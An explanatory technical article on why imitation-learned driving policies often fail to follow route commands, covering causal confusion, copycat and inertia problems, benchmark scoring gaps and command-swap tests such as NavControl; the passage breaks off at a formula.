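# Goal compliance failures in imitation-learned driving policies

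## How a driving policy learns by imitation and is told where to go

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns sensor readings into a planned path, or directly into steering and acceleration. Developers often build one by imitation learning, in which they record skilled drivers and train a neural network to reproduce their driving. The network also receives a route input indicating where the passenger wants to go, which may be as simple as the word "left" before a junction. A goal compliance failure occurs when the policy plans a different path from the one the route input specifies, even though the specified path is open and safe.

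Suppose a car approaches a junction at 40 km/h in a lane that allows it to turn left or go straight. The route turns left, but the policy plans a smooth path straight across the junction, staying in lane and clear of other traffic. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure using real recordings. When they changed the command to "right" at a junction where the recorded driver had turned left, two published planners, Hydra-MDP and TransFuser, still planned the left turn, and a third, SSR, strayed from the driving path. Across the whole set of junctions, Hydra-MDP failed to follow more than 30% of the substituted commands.

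### Behaviour cloning and the missing destination

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on driving data. The training set consists of pairs $(o_i, a_i)$: an observation, for instance a camera image together with the car's speed, and the action that the recorded driver took at that moment. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network $F$ to minimise the total mismatch

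$$\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i;\theta),\,a_i\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ varies from system to system. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to output steering and acceleration, and its loss is the squared error in steering plus a weighted squared error in acceleration. Planners on current benchmarks mostly output waypoints instead, which are the positions the car should occupy at fixed moments over the next few seconds. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026, preprint) penalises the absolute difference between the planned waypoints and the recorded ones. *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) trains a network to output a probability distribution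 over actions, and the cloning part of the training raises the probability of the action the driver took.

All these versions assume that the observation determines the action. That assumption is good enough for keeping to a lane, but it fails at a junction, where the same view precedes a left turn in one recording and straight driving in another because the drivers were going to different places. Kishky, Eraqi and Elsayed (2024) note in *End-to-end Steering for Autonomous Vehicles via Conditional Imitation Co-learning* that a function gives one output for each input. No function from views to actions can therefore fit both recordings.

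The network's behavior then depends on the training loss. Suppose that 100 recordings begin with an identical view of the junction, that 70 drivers hold the wheel straight (steering 0), and that 30 turn left (steering −0.5, on a scale where −1 is full left). The mean, −0.15, minimizes squared error, but steering at that angle neither makes the turn nor keeps the car straight. The median, 0, minimizes absolute error, so a policy trained on that loss always drives straight on. A network that outputs a distribution can represent both branches, but sampling from it picks one at random, in proportion to how often the recorded drivers took it. None of these policies takes into account where the passenger wants to go. Codevilla and colleagues trace the difficulty back to Pomerleau's ALVINN, a road-following network of the late 1980s, whose chosen direction could swing back and forth at a fork.

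Their answer was conditional imitation learning. They write the driver's intention as a hidden variable $h$, so that the action depends on both $o$ and $h$, and they give the network a command $c$ that carries the useful part of $h$. While recording, the driver pressed a button as soon as the intended manoeuvre became clear: continue along the road, or turn left, go straight or turn right at the next intersection. The objective becomes

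$$\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i;\theta),\,a_i\big),$$

and once training is over, a passenger or a route planner supplies $c$.

In 2017, Codevilla and colleagues tested command conditioning in a simulated town, using two hours of human driving as training data and 50 pairs of start and goal points at least a kilometre apart. The policy that was never told its destination reached the goal in 20% of episodes, and their best command-conditioned policy did so in 88%. The ranking reversed for distance driven between infractions (collisions or leaving the lane), which was 5.76 km for the policy without a destination and 2.34 km for the one that took commands. Their explanation is that a car without a destination can take the easier way at every junction.

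Adding $c$ to the inputs makes it possible for the policy to follow commands but does not ensure that it will. Codevilla and colleagues caution that a network that receives the command alongside its other inputs "is not forced to take the commands into account". The loss rewards accurate copying of the recorded action, regardless of which inputs the network uses.

### What the planner receives

Those other inputs fall into three groups. The first describes the surroundings: camera images, sometimes lidar (laser range scans), or, in research on planning alone, a finished map with the positions of other road users. The second is the ego state, the vehicle's current motion: speed, acceleration, steering or yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating). The third is motion history, the vehicle's past positions or speeds. In nuPlan, a planning benchmark, the planner receives two seconds of history,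 according to Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*.

Ego state and route input often enter the network together. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, August 2026 preprint) describes a planner that concatenates two numbers for velocity, two for acceleration and four for the command, then encodes all eight as one vector. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper behind a widely used benchmark, defines "ego status" as speed, acceleration and navigation goal together, so a baseline described as "ego status only" also receives the command. Testing whether a policy follows its route or its own motion requires separating the two inputs.

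The route input itself takes several forms:

- A driving command is a choice from a small fixed set, usually left, straight or right, which the network receives as a vector with a single 1 in it.
- A target point is a position on the route ahead, in coordinates relative to the car.
- A route path is a series of points along the road. Hua and colleagues sample theirs from road centrelines up to 40 metres ahead and add noise to imitate positioning errors.
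- A sentence can carry what a navigation app says aloud. The version of Hua and colleagues gives the current manoeuvre with its distance and time, and then the manoeuvre after it.

In the running example, these would be the label "left", a point some way down the left-hand road, a line of points curving into that road, and the instruction "turn left in 30 metres, then keep right".

A command's reliability depends on how it was labelled. On nuScenes, an older dataset, most planners receive a command derived from where the recorded driver ended up, which reveals part of the trajectory they are meant to predict. *NAVSIM* avoids this by deriving the command from the map's lane graph. Hua and colleagues show two further errors. A car going straight on through a roundabout moves so far sideways that the labelling rule marks it as turning left, and a car changing lanes early for a distant turn is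 labelled "go forward". A network trained on many such examples may learn to give the command little weight.

### Open-loop, closed-loop and what lies between

Open-loop evaluation compares a policy's plan with a recorded drive. The recorded car follows the same path whatever the policy outputs, so one error never leads to another. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's output moves the car and so affects the next observation. Cloned policies do worse here because each error takes them a little further from the situations in their training data. Bronstein and colleagues cite a worst case in which the total error grows with the square of the drive's length.

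The term "non-reactive" means different things in nuPlan and NAVSIM. In nuPlan's non-reactive closed-loop mode, the policy replans continually while the other vehicles replay their recorded motion. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic, but it queries the policy only once, and a controller then steers a simulated car along the fixed four-second plan. Because the policy cannot respond to the consequences of its plan, *S2Planner* (2026), a recent preprint, treats the NAVSIM result as a measure of the proposed path and not of driving over a longer stretch. Some papers, including one by Hua and colleagues, nevertheless call NAVSIM closed-loop.

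Most of the evidence on route compliance comes from five datasets and test beds. nuScenes is a set of recorded drives that its makers labelled for perception tasks such as object detection. Researchers also adopted it for planning, although about 75% of its scenarios are trivial straight driving. nuPlan holds 1,300 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, cut into 15-second scenarios for open-loop and closed-loop tests. It gives the planner a goal position and a sequence of road segments to follow, but does not simulate camera images.

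NAVSIM takes a selection of nuPlan's recordings and adds back the camera images. It leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading, and has about 103,000 samples for training and 12,000 for testing. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, which makes the other vehicles reactive and adds a second stage. In this stage, the policy plans again from synthetic views near the point its first plan would have reached.

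CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with artificial towns, traffic and pedestrians. A policy drives in closed loop along one fixed route per episode, and the usual scores combine how much of the route it completed with the infractions it committed. Bench2Drive runs in CARLA and has 220 routes, five for each of 44 interactive scenarios. *DriveDPO* (2025) defines Bench2Drive's success rate as the share of routes on which the car reaches the destination in time without a violation, and its driving score as a combination of route completion and penalties.

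### The PDM score

NAVSIM condenses each four-second plan into one number, the PDM score, which takes its name from a rule-based planner, the Predictive Driver Model:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. A 0 on either makes the whole score 0. TTC is 0 if at any moment the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, would hit something within a set time. C measures comfort, using limits on acceleration and jerk. EP, ego progress, is the distance covered along the centre of the route, divided by an estimate of how far the car could safely have gone. The evaluator computes the score for each scene and then averages the scores, so, as *S2Planner* points out, applying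 the formula to published average subscores does not reproduce the published total.

No term in the formula measures whether the plan obeyed the command. Ego progress (EP) comes closest, but Wu and colleagues object that it measures closeness to the nearest point of the centreline and gives partial credit to paths that leave the route. The running example supports their objection. The car drives straight across the junction, hits nothing, stays on the road and rides smoothly, so it would score 7/12, or 0.58, even with no progress. But it does earn some progress, because driving towards the junction counts on either path until the two separate. With EP at 0.6, the score is 0.83, close to the average of 0.84 that *NAVSIM* reports for TransFuser over the whole test set.

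The extended score in NAVSIM's second version adds terms for traffic lights, lane keeping, further aspects of comfort and "driving direction compliance". This last term penalises driving into oncoming traffic and doesn't measure whether the policy follows the direction in the command.

Bench2Drive penalizes a missed turn because the car must reach its destination, but it tests each scene with only one instruction. This limitation is more serious on recorded data, where the one instruction is the manoeuvre the driver actually carried out. A policy that guesses the driver's next move then produces the same path and score as a policy that follows the command. Bronstein and colleagues add that the other vehicles in a recording were responding to the expert's manoeuvre, such as a left turn, so their movements can lead a policy along the expert's route. They conclude that testing a policy on the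 expert's own goals will overstate its performance, and they test theirs on new goals.

### Ignoring, bungling and declining

A car may miss a turn for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different fix.

The policy may ignore the route. In the running example, if the command changes from "left" to "straight" and everything else stays the same, the plan hardly changes. Hydra-MDP and TransFuser both behaved this way in Wu and colleagues' junction example, and better steering or perception would not have helped either model.

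A policy can also respond to the route but drive badly. Codevilla and colleagues gave one of their baselines an accurate vector pointing to its destination instead of commands. It completed only 24% of episodes, hardly more than the policy with no destination at all, because it eventually left the road trying to cut straight across to the goal. It had the right direction but could not turn it into a sequence of drivable turns. SSR's stray path under the changed command may be another example, though one picture is not enough to tell. Distinguishing poor driving from ignoring the route requires separate measures, like those of Wu and colleagues, who check whether a plan ends on the commanded route and separately score its safety, progress and comfort.

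The remaining possibility is that the policy is right not to follow the instruction, because doing so would be unsafe or impossible in that scene. For example, a pedestrian may be standing at the entrance to the left-hand road. The test itself can also cause this problem. Bronstein and colleagues observe that when other vehicles only replay a recording, a new route may be impossible to follow without a traffic conflict, so they simulate vehicles that react.

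Wu and colleagues limit their test to commands that the map permits at junctions the car would reach within about two seconds. This filter removes the plainly impossible turns, but it checks only lane geometry and distance. If the example car were 11 metres from the junction and still travelling at 40 km/h, it would have to brake at nearly 5 m/s² to enter the left turn at 15 km/h. That is harder than the 4 m/s² that Cao and colleagues take as the plausible limit when they generate synthetic starting points. Such a scene could pass the filter, so some of the refusals that such a test counts as disobedience may be sound driving.

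## Why imitation teaches a policy to continue its motion and disregard the route

A policy can disregard its route and still reproduce its training data almost perfectly. In the earlier example, the car approaches the junction at 40 km/h. A recorded driver who means to turn left comes off the accelerator early, brakes, and then starts to turn, while a driver who means to go straight on does none of this. A network that receives speed and yaw rate can therefore distinguish the two recordings well before the junction, without using the command.

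The braking and the turn go together because both come from the driver's intention, the hidden variable $h$ of conditional imitation learning. If $a_{t-1}$ is the driver's previous action, $m_t$ the car's present motion and $a_t$ the next action, the causal structure is

$$h \to a_{t-1} \to m_t, \qquad h \to a_t.$$

The car's motion therefore predicts the driver's next action but is not the reason for it. If a passenger had touched the brake, a driver who intended to go straight would still have done so. A policy that infers the driver's intention from the car's motion is taking a kinematic shortcut.

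Planners have a legitimate use for some motion information. A car at 40 km/h will cover about 11 metres in the next second whatever the driver intends, so a planner needs the speed to output waypoints that the car can reach. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* that a policy without its speed cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. But a policy can also use speed to guess what the driver plans to do, and the training loss does not separate the two uses. Methods that withhold or blur motion information to prevent this guessing therefore risk removing the physical information that the planner needs.

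The shortcut fails once the policy drives, because the car's motion now results from the policy's own earlier plans. Suppose the car has not begun to slow for the left turn. Its speed then matches that of the recorded drivers who went straight, so the policy plans to go straight and holds that speed. At the next step, the car's motion is an even stronger cue to go straight, which the passenger's instruction to turn left has to overcome.

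### Causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a cloned policy relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of the action's cause. This does no harm on recordings and shows up only when the policy drives. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with two hypothetical networks trained on the same drives. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked. Network A learns to brake when the light is on, which gives a low training error but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the car brakes. Network B can't see the light, so it learns to brake for pedestrians.

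In their formal version, the observation consists of variables $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Some of these cause the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous observation and the previous action influence all of them, so a nuisance variable can still correlate with the next action. In recordings the previous action was the expert's, but in deployment it is the imitator's, so the correlation may not hold. A robust policy should match what the expert would do if someone set the variables by hand, written $p(A \mid do(X))$ in causal theory. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make the expert brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy that matches the expert under every such intervention must have the right set of causes.

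Their experiments used simple control tasks: MountainCar (a car that must rock its way up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. In the "confounded" version of each task, the imitating policy also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number at an unknown position or as a symbol drawn on the game screen. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the extra number and the screen had no symbol. Both imitating policies had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations.

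Both also reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. When they acted in the environment, the original policy approached the expert's reward as demonstrations were added, while the confounded policy needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss but also lower reward, so a developer choosing between the two on recorded data would have picked the worse policy.

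For driving, de Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies on overhead images in the video game GTA V. One policy also received the car's past positions. It predicted held-out demonstrations better than the policy without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30. It also had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though with spreads of 5.72 and 2.55, that difference alone would be weak evidence. A kinematic shortcut would produce this pattern, but these figures do not establish which part of the history the policy used.

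An easier way to diagnose the problem would be to identify the causes from the recordings. A standard statistical test checks whether a variable still provides information about the action once the previous observation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues applied it to confounded MountainCar. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. After the researchers accounted for the previous step, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would have rejected the true causes along with the false one. The previous step already determined all three variables, so they added almost no information about the action.

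They note in passing that a constant goal raises the same difficulty, which matters for route inputs. If the command has been "left" for the last five seconds, the previous step already contains it, so the current command will appear to add nothing in the test, even if the driver always obeys it. Finding out whether the driver responds to the command therefore requires changing an input and observing the response.

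### How de Haan and colleagues repaired it

Their repair does this in two stages. They first train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. For each training example they draw a random mask $G$ of zeros and ones, blank out the variables marked zero, and give the network both the remaining variables and the mask:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

With $n$ variables this yields a policy for each of $2^n$ possible sets of causes.

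The second stage selects a mask. In "policy execution" mode, the system acts under a sampled mask, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps or hurts. It then samples promising masks more often and keeps the best one. In "expert query" mode, the researchers collect the situations in which the masked policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do, and score each mask by how well its policy matches the answers.

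On MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution earned nearly as much reward as the unconfounded policy after tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first used a separate network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. On Pong and UpNDown, policy execution matched an unconfounded policy that used the same compression, and it improved performance on Enduro. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games.

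The method needs variables that separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three variables so that each mixed the two, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They acknowledge that they had validated the method only in fairly simple synthetic settings. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) object that its complexity grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it would require too much computation for driving. Their objection seems right about the number of subsets the network must cover, but less so about the search, which fits only one weight per variable.

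For route compliance, the reward must also depend on whether the policy follows the command. On a benchmark with one command per scene, a mask that removes the command could still receive the maximum reward, because the policy can already infer the expert's manoeuvre from the other inputs.

### The copycat problem

In all the confounded tasks of 2019, the misleading variable was the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that this is the usual form of causal confusion when a policy sees past observations. They call it the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to repeat the expert's previous action instead of choosing the next one. In their example, a car waits at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green and presses the accelerator at every step afterwards. A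 policy that copies the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, which is one mistake in more than 300 frames for a 30-second wait at ten frames a second. But when the same policy drives the car, it keeps repeating its own braking and never pulls away.

Wen and colleagues propose that the problem occurs only when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its observations. Driving meets both conditions, since steering and speed change slowly and two successive positions reveal the speed.

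To test for copying, they trained policies on two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policies were more predictable than their experts in all six tasks. The network's squared error on the clones' actions ranged from about a third of its error on the expert's (HalfCheetah) to about a fortieth (Humanoid). Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Part of the gap in predictability could arise because a clone averages out random variation in the expert's actions, which makes its own actions easier to predict. But some HalfCheetah clones never started to move, which is harder to explain this way.

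In five of the six tasks, policies with two observations still beat policies with one, because a single observation of joint positions contains no velocities. This result differs from the GTA V result and fits the double role of motion described above.

Copying past actions may not explain all the harm that history causes. *MOON* (2026), a preprint on agents that follow written directions, describes policies that stay on a wrong course because of the images they retain. When *MOON* replaced those images with copies of the current frame or with noise, most of the harm remained, even though noise contains no past action to copy.

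### The inertia problem and NoCrash

The inertia problem is a narrower failure that can occur even when the policy receives no history. A stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so a policy that receives its current speed learns to associate zero speed with zero acceleration. It then stops too much and has trouble setting off again. Codevilla and colleagues described and measured the problem in 2019 in the CARLA simulator, using a successor to the command-conditioned policy of 2017.

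Their policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a command, and it learned from an automated driver with full knowledge of the simulated town. They collected 100 hours of usable driving but trained on 10 hours by default. They tested the policy on NoCrash, a benchmark they built with three tasks (an empty town, regular traffic and dense traffic) of 25 trips each. A trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision above a set force. The hardest setting combines a town and weather that are both absent from training.

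A trip counted as an inertia failure when the car stood still with no throttle applied for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In the new town and weather with no traffic, the policy trained on 10 hours of data succeeded in 91% of trips and timed out in 4%. With 100 hours, success fell to 55% and timeouts rose to 42%. In regular traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%.

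In the same unfamiliar setting, the 100-hour policy ran 78% of its red lights and the 10-hour policy ran 64%, so stopping at more red lights does not explain the extra waiting. More data did not always increase timeouts, which fell from 13% to 8% in the new town with familiar weather and no traffic. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the decline in performance to data whose variety grows too slowly compared with its most common behaviour. When they trained an older, smaller network on the new recordings, it fitted little besides the stretches where the demonstrator was stopped at traffic lights.

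Their remedy was to add an auxiliary task, in which a second output predicted the car's speed from the image alone. This output shared its image-processing layers with the part that drives, so those layers had to learn to detect visual signs of an appropriate speed, such as free space ahead, a curve or the state of a traffic light. The driving part still received the measured speed, but it could now also use these visual signs. The table gives the percentage of successful trips.

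| Traffic | Familiar town and weather, without speed prediction | With | New town and weather, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The gains are large in some conditions but very small for regular traffic in the new town. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that refused to set off, and they did not regard speed prediction as a final solution. Some of the difference in the table could also come from the random seed used in training. They trained the same model twelve times and estimated that the seed could shift success in dense traffic by around 40%, but the uncertainty they give for the comparison reflects variation between simulator runs rather than between seeds.

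Samsami and colleagues later pointed out that reducing inertia can cause collisions, because a policy that presses the accelerator more readily will also do so behind a stationary car. They therefore measured both, and counted a trip as inertia if the car was almost motionless for at least the last 15 seconds. Their method compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps only those whose past values improve a forecast of the car's speed, of which there were two. In CARLA, inertia fell by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. The selection test assumes that the data include everything that influences the speed. The driver's intention would violate this assumption, because it influences the speed but isn't in the data.

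All this work is several years old and used networks that were small by present standards. It established how a cloned policy comes to rely on its own motion. None of the experiments changed only the command, so concluding that the policy also disregards the route requires a further argument about what the command contributes during training.

### Why the command adds little to the training loss

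A command can lower the training loss only in frames where the possible routes lead to different actions and the other inputs don't already show which action the driver will take. Such frames are rare. On an ordinary stretch of road, the next four seconds of driving are the same whether the command is "left", "straight" or "right", and most nuScenes scenarios are of this kind. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 frames are close enough to a junction for the routes to differ, and that motion reveals the manoeuvre in 95% of those. The command could then help a network that already uses motion in only 500 frames, or 0.5% of the data. These numbers are invented, but motion can be a strong clue. The demonstrator in the NoCrash work drove at a steady 35 km/h on straights and slowed to about 15 km/h for turns, so its speed alone helped to predict the manoeuvre, although it also slowed for pedestrians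 and other cars.

Recordings also don't show the same situation twice with different commands, which Wu and colleagues name as one of the two root causes of poor compliance. Another driver may have turned right at the same junction on another day, but that driver also slowed differently and perhaps chose a different lane. The network can learn to link the change of path to any of these differences.

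The way developers produce the command weakens it further. Hua and colleagues explain that, in datasets of real driving, the command usually comes from the recorded path. A rule checks the car's position a fixed time or distance ahead and assigns "left" if the car has moved far enough to the left. In the preprint *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026) contrast such labels with instructions spoken before the manoeuvre. They observe that changing a label written afterwards could not have changed the drive, though the label can still predict it. They add that a policy trained on such labels may still learn to obey new ones.

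Timing is a more practical worry. Suppose the rule bases each label on the car's position three seconds later. A driver who brakes gently, at 1.5 m/s², takes about 4.6 seconds to slow from 40 km/h to a turning speed of 15 km/h. For at least the first 1.6 seconds of braking, the position three seconds ahead is still on the approach road, so the label is "straight" even though the car is already slowing for a left turn. By the time the label changes, the car's motion has indicated the turn for at least 1.6 seconds. A passenger or navigation app would have given the instruction much earlier, but the network has seen few examples of a command that arrives before the driver reacts to it.

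The misleading labels at roundabouts and before early lane changes, described earlier, add to the problem. When a car labelled "go forward" is already moving into the next lane, its sideways motion predicts what it will do next better than the label does. Each such example lowers the accuracy of the label relative to that of the motion, and a well-trained network should follow whichever is more accurate.

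### A worked example of conflicting cues

Suppose a car is equally likely to turn left or go straight at the junction, and that in the training data its motion indicates the manoeuvre correctly in 95% of frames and the command label in 90%. For a given manoeuvre, errors in one cue are independent of errors in the other, so a frame can have both cues right, only the motion right, only the command right, or both wrong.

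| Motion | Label | Share of frames |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 |
| correct | wrong | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| wrong | correct | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
| wrong | wrong | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |

The cues conflict in the two middle rows, which make up 14% of frames. Given a conflict, the probability that the motion is right is

$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.045} \approx 0.68.$$

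If the label is "left" but the car is moving as if it will go straight, the best prediction of what the recorded driver did is "straight", with 68% confidence. A network that learns to predict this has correctly solved the problem it was trained on.

The policy's behavior then depends on its loss, as it did for the policy without a command. With the same steering values, it drives straight under absolute error, steers at about −0.16 under squared error, and turns left 32% of the time if it samples from a distribution.

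Adding the command label also leaves accuracy unchanged. Motion alone picks the right manoeuvre in 95% of frames. The best rule that uses both cues follows them when they agree and follows the motion when they conflict, so it is right in 0.855 + 0.095 = 0.95 of frames. A loss that scores probabilities does improve, from 0.286 to 0.171 bits per frame, because agreement between the cues justifies more confidence. A network trained with such a loss would learn to use the command but would still favour the motion whenever the two disagreed. Changing the command would alter its plans a little, but usually not enough to make them follow the new command.

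When the two cues disagree about two equally likely manoeuvres and their errors are independent, the best predictor follows the cue that is more often right. But assuming independence makes the label look more useful than it is. Suppose the label were still right in 90% of frames, but its errors included every frame in which the motion is misleading. The label would then never correct the motion, and whenever the two disagreed, the motion would be right.

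These proportions no longer hold in deployment. A passenger's command is right by definition, since it states where the passenger wants to go, and the motion is only as informative as the policy's own earlier plans. A predictor fitted to the recordings still weights the motion as heavily as it did in training.

### If the label is always right

If the label is perfectly accurate and the motion is still correct 95% of the time, the motion is wrong whenever the two conflict. The best predictor therefore always follows the label, and its accuracy rises from 95% to 100%. Conflicting cues can't explain why a policy trained on such labels would still disregard them, so the cause must be that training failed to find the best predictor.

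There are reasons why it might. Imagine a very simple network that outputs a probability of turning left and learns one weight for the motion and one for the command. Before it has learned anything it outputs 0.5, and the average push that training exerts on the command weight (the gradient of the loss) has size 0.5. Suppose it then learns the motion first and gives the manoeuvre that the motion indicates a probability of 0.95. In 95% of junction frames its error is now 0.05, and in the other 5% it is 0.95, so the average push on the command weight has fallen to

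$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

less than a fifth of what it was. Half of that comes from the rare frames in which the motion misleads. The push is still not zero, and with enough training this small network would come to rely on the command. A large network that must also learn to see, and whose training stops when the error on validation recordings stops improving, may not get that far. Frames with a conflict are as rare in the validation recordings as in the training set, so the validation error barely registers what is missing.

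This is arithmetic on a toy model, and the 2019 experiments do not confirm it. In Pong, the previous action lowered the validation loss, so even a perfect training procedure could have produced a policy that used it. Better labels should help if noisy labels are the cause, but if the labels are already accurate, the developer has to make conflicts more common in training or weight them more heavily.

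### The lane and the scene as rival cues

The surroundings, as well as the car's motion, can provide clues to the recorded driver's route. A driver who meant to turn left may have moved into the left-hand lane long before the junction. Arrows on the road, a green filter light and the behaviour of other cars can also be clues, and a camera image contains them even when the network receives no speed input. A policy that disregards its command could be relying on any of these clues.

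Hua and colleagues attribute disregard of the command to excessive reliance on the local scene. They altered the commands given to TransFuser on NAVSIM and found that its PDM score hardly changed, from 84.0 with the correct command to 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones. The score has no term for obeying the command, so it could have stayed level even if the plans had changed. But at an open junction where the recorded driver turned right, TransFuser followed neither "go forward" nor "turn left", and it planned about as well with the command set to "unknown" as with the correct one. Some other input must have indicated the right turn. TransFuser also receives the ego state, which Hua and colleagues left unchanged, so the result does not show whether the model relied on the scene or on the car's motion.

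The same policy did respond to a command in a roundabout where the recorded driver turned left. Given the command "turn right", it planned a path against the traffic. The command's influence therefore seems to vary with the scene.

Rival cues also reinforce one another. Suppose the worked example also included the lane, which indicates the manoeuvre correctly in 95% of frames, with errors independent of those in the motion and the label. If the lane and the motion both indicate straight on while the label is "left", going straight on has weight 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.090 and turning left has weight 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.002. The best predictor goes straight on with 98% confidence. Even if the label were right in 99% of frames, the predictor would still favour straight on, by 78% to 22%. The label would have to be right in more than 99.7% of frames to outweigh both cues. Real lanes and real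 motion are not independent, so 99.7% is too high, but a label reliable enough to outweigh the motion alone may still be outweighed by the motion and the lane together.

A policy that ignores its command may therefore be following the lane rather than relying on a kinematic shortcut. In that case, removing the speed input will make its driving worse without improving its compliance. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to vary the motion while keeping the images fixed, then do the reverse. A policy should also sometimes follow the lane instead of its command. In a lane marked for left turns only, turning left may be the lawful plan even when the command is "straight".

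## Testing whether the plan changes when the command changes

A planner that receives no command can still end most of its plans on the recorded driver's route. In *NaviHydra*, an earlier version of their work on the compliance gap, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with and without the command. On NAVSIM's test set, the version without the command finished on the route in 89.6% of scenes and had a PDM score of 91.6, compared with 97.8% and 92.1 for the version with it. Most scenes offer only one sensible direction, and in the others, cues besides the command often reveal the manoeuvre.

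A command-swap test removes this advantage. The tester runs the policy on the same scene, with the same motion, under different commands, and checks whether each plan follows its command.

### The procedure

The tester starts with junctions where the map permits at least two directions and the plan is long enough to show which one the policy takes. Suppose the car in the running example brakes from 40 to 15 km/h at 3 m/s² and then holds that speed. It covers about 25 metres in four seconds. If the left-hand road begins 40 metres ahead, correct plans for "left" and "straight" follow the same line, so planning one path for both is not an error.

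This is why Wu and colleagues set a limit of about two seconds to the junction. *PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a recent preprint, instead measures when the car reaches the point where the two routes separate. It defines that point as where the routes are 1.5 metres apart, or 12 degrees apart in heading, at three successive positions spaced half a metre along the road. Even with a two-second limit, the separation may be 22 metres away at 40 km/h, and the braking car gets only about 3 metres past it before the plan ends.

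Every input except the command then stays as recorded, including the images, lidar, speed and motion history. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) explains that a planner can read the current command and those from three earlier frames, spaced half a second apart. Changing only the latest command simulates a passenger who has just changed their mind, while changing all four simulates an instruction that has stood for at least 1.5 seconds. If the planner reads the earlier frames, the tester should report which of these changes the test used. If the policy draws its plans at random, the random seed should also stay fixed. Running the same command under several seeds shows how much the plans vary without a change in command.

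The tester issues each feasible command in turn, including the original, and classifies each resulting plan against the map, because comparing the plans only with each other would count any small variation as a response. Li and colleagues assign a plan to a route if the last part of the plan lies at least 0.5 metres closer to that route than to the other. They also check that the change is lasting and points towards the commanded road. A change can qualify if the plan shifts sideways by at least 0.85 metres, both at its end and across its last three points, and most of the plan shifts the same way.

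Direction and safety need separate scores so that the tester can distinguish a policy that ignores its command from one that responds to it but drives badly. Testing a copy of the policy trained without the command also helps, because the result shows how well a planner can score while ignoring the command.

### NavControl

Wu and colleagues built their test set, NavControl, from the NAVSIM test set by keeping junction scenes with more than one permitted direction. The version in *NaviHydra* has 1,884 samples from 121 scenarios and applies all three commands to every sample, even where the map does not permit one of them. The current version has 1,512 scenarios and uses only feasible commands, which gives 3,531 samples. If every scenario has two or three feasible commands, 1,005 have two and 507 have three.

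Their measure of direction is navigation compliance, or NAVI. For a plan $T$ whose last waypoint is $(x_N, y_N)$,

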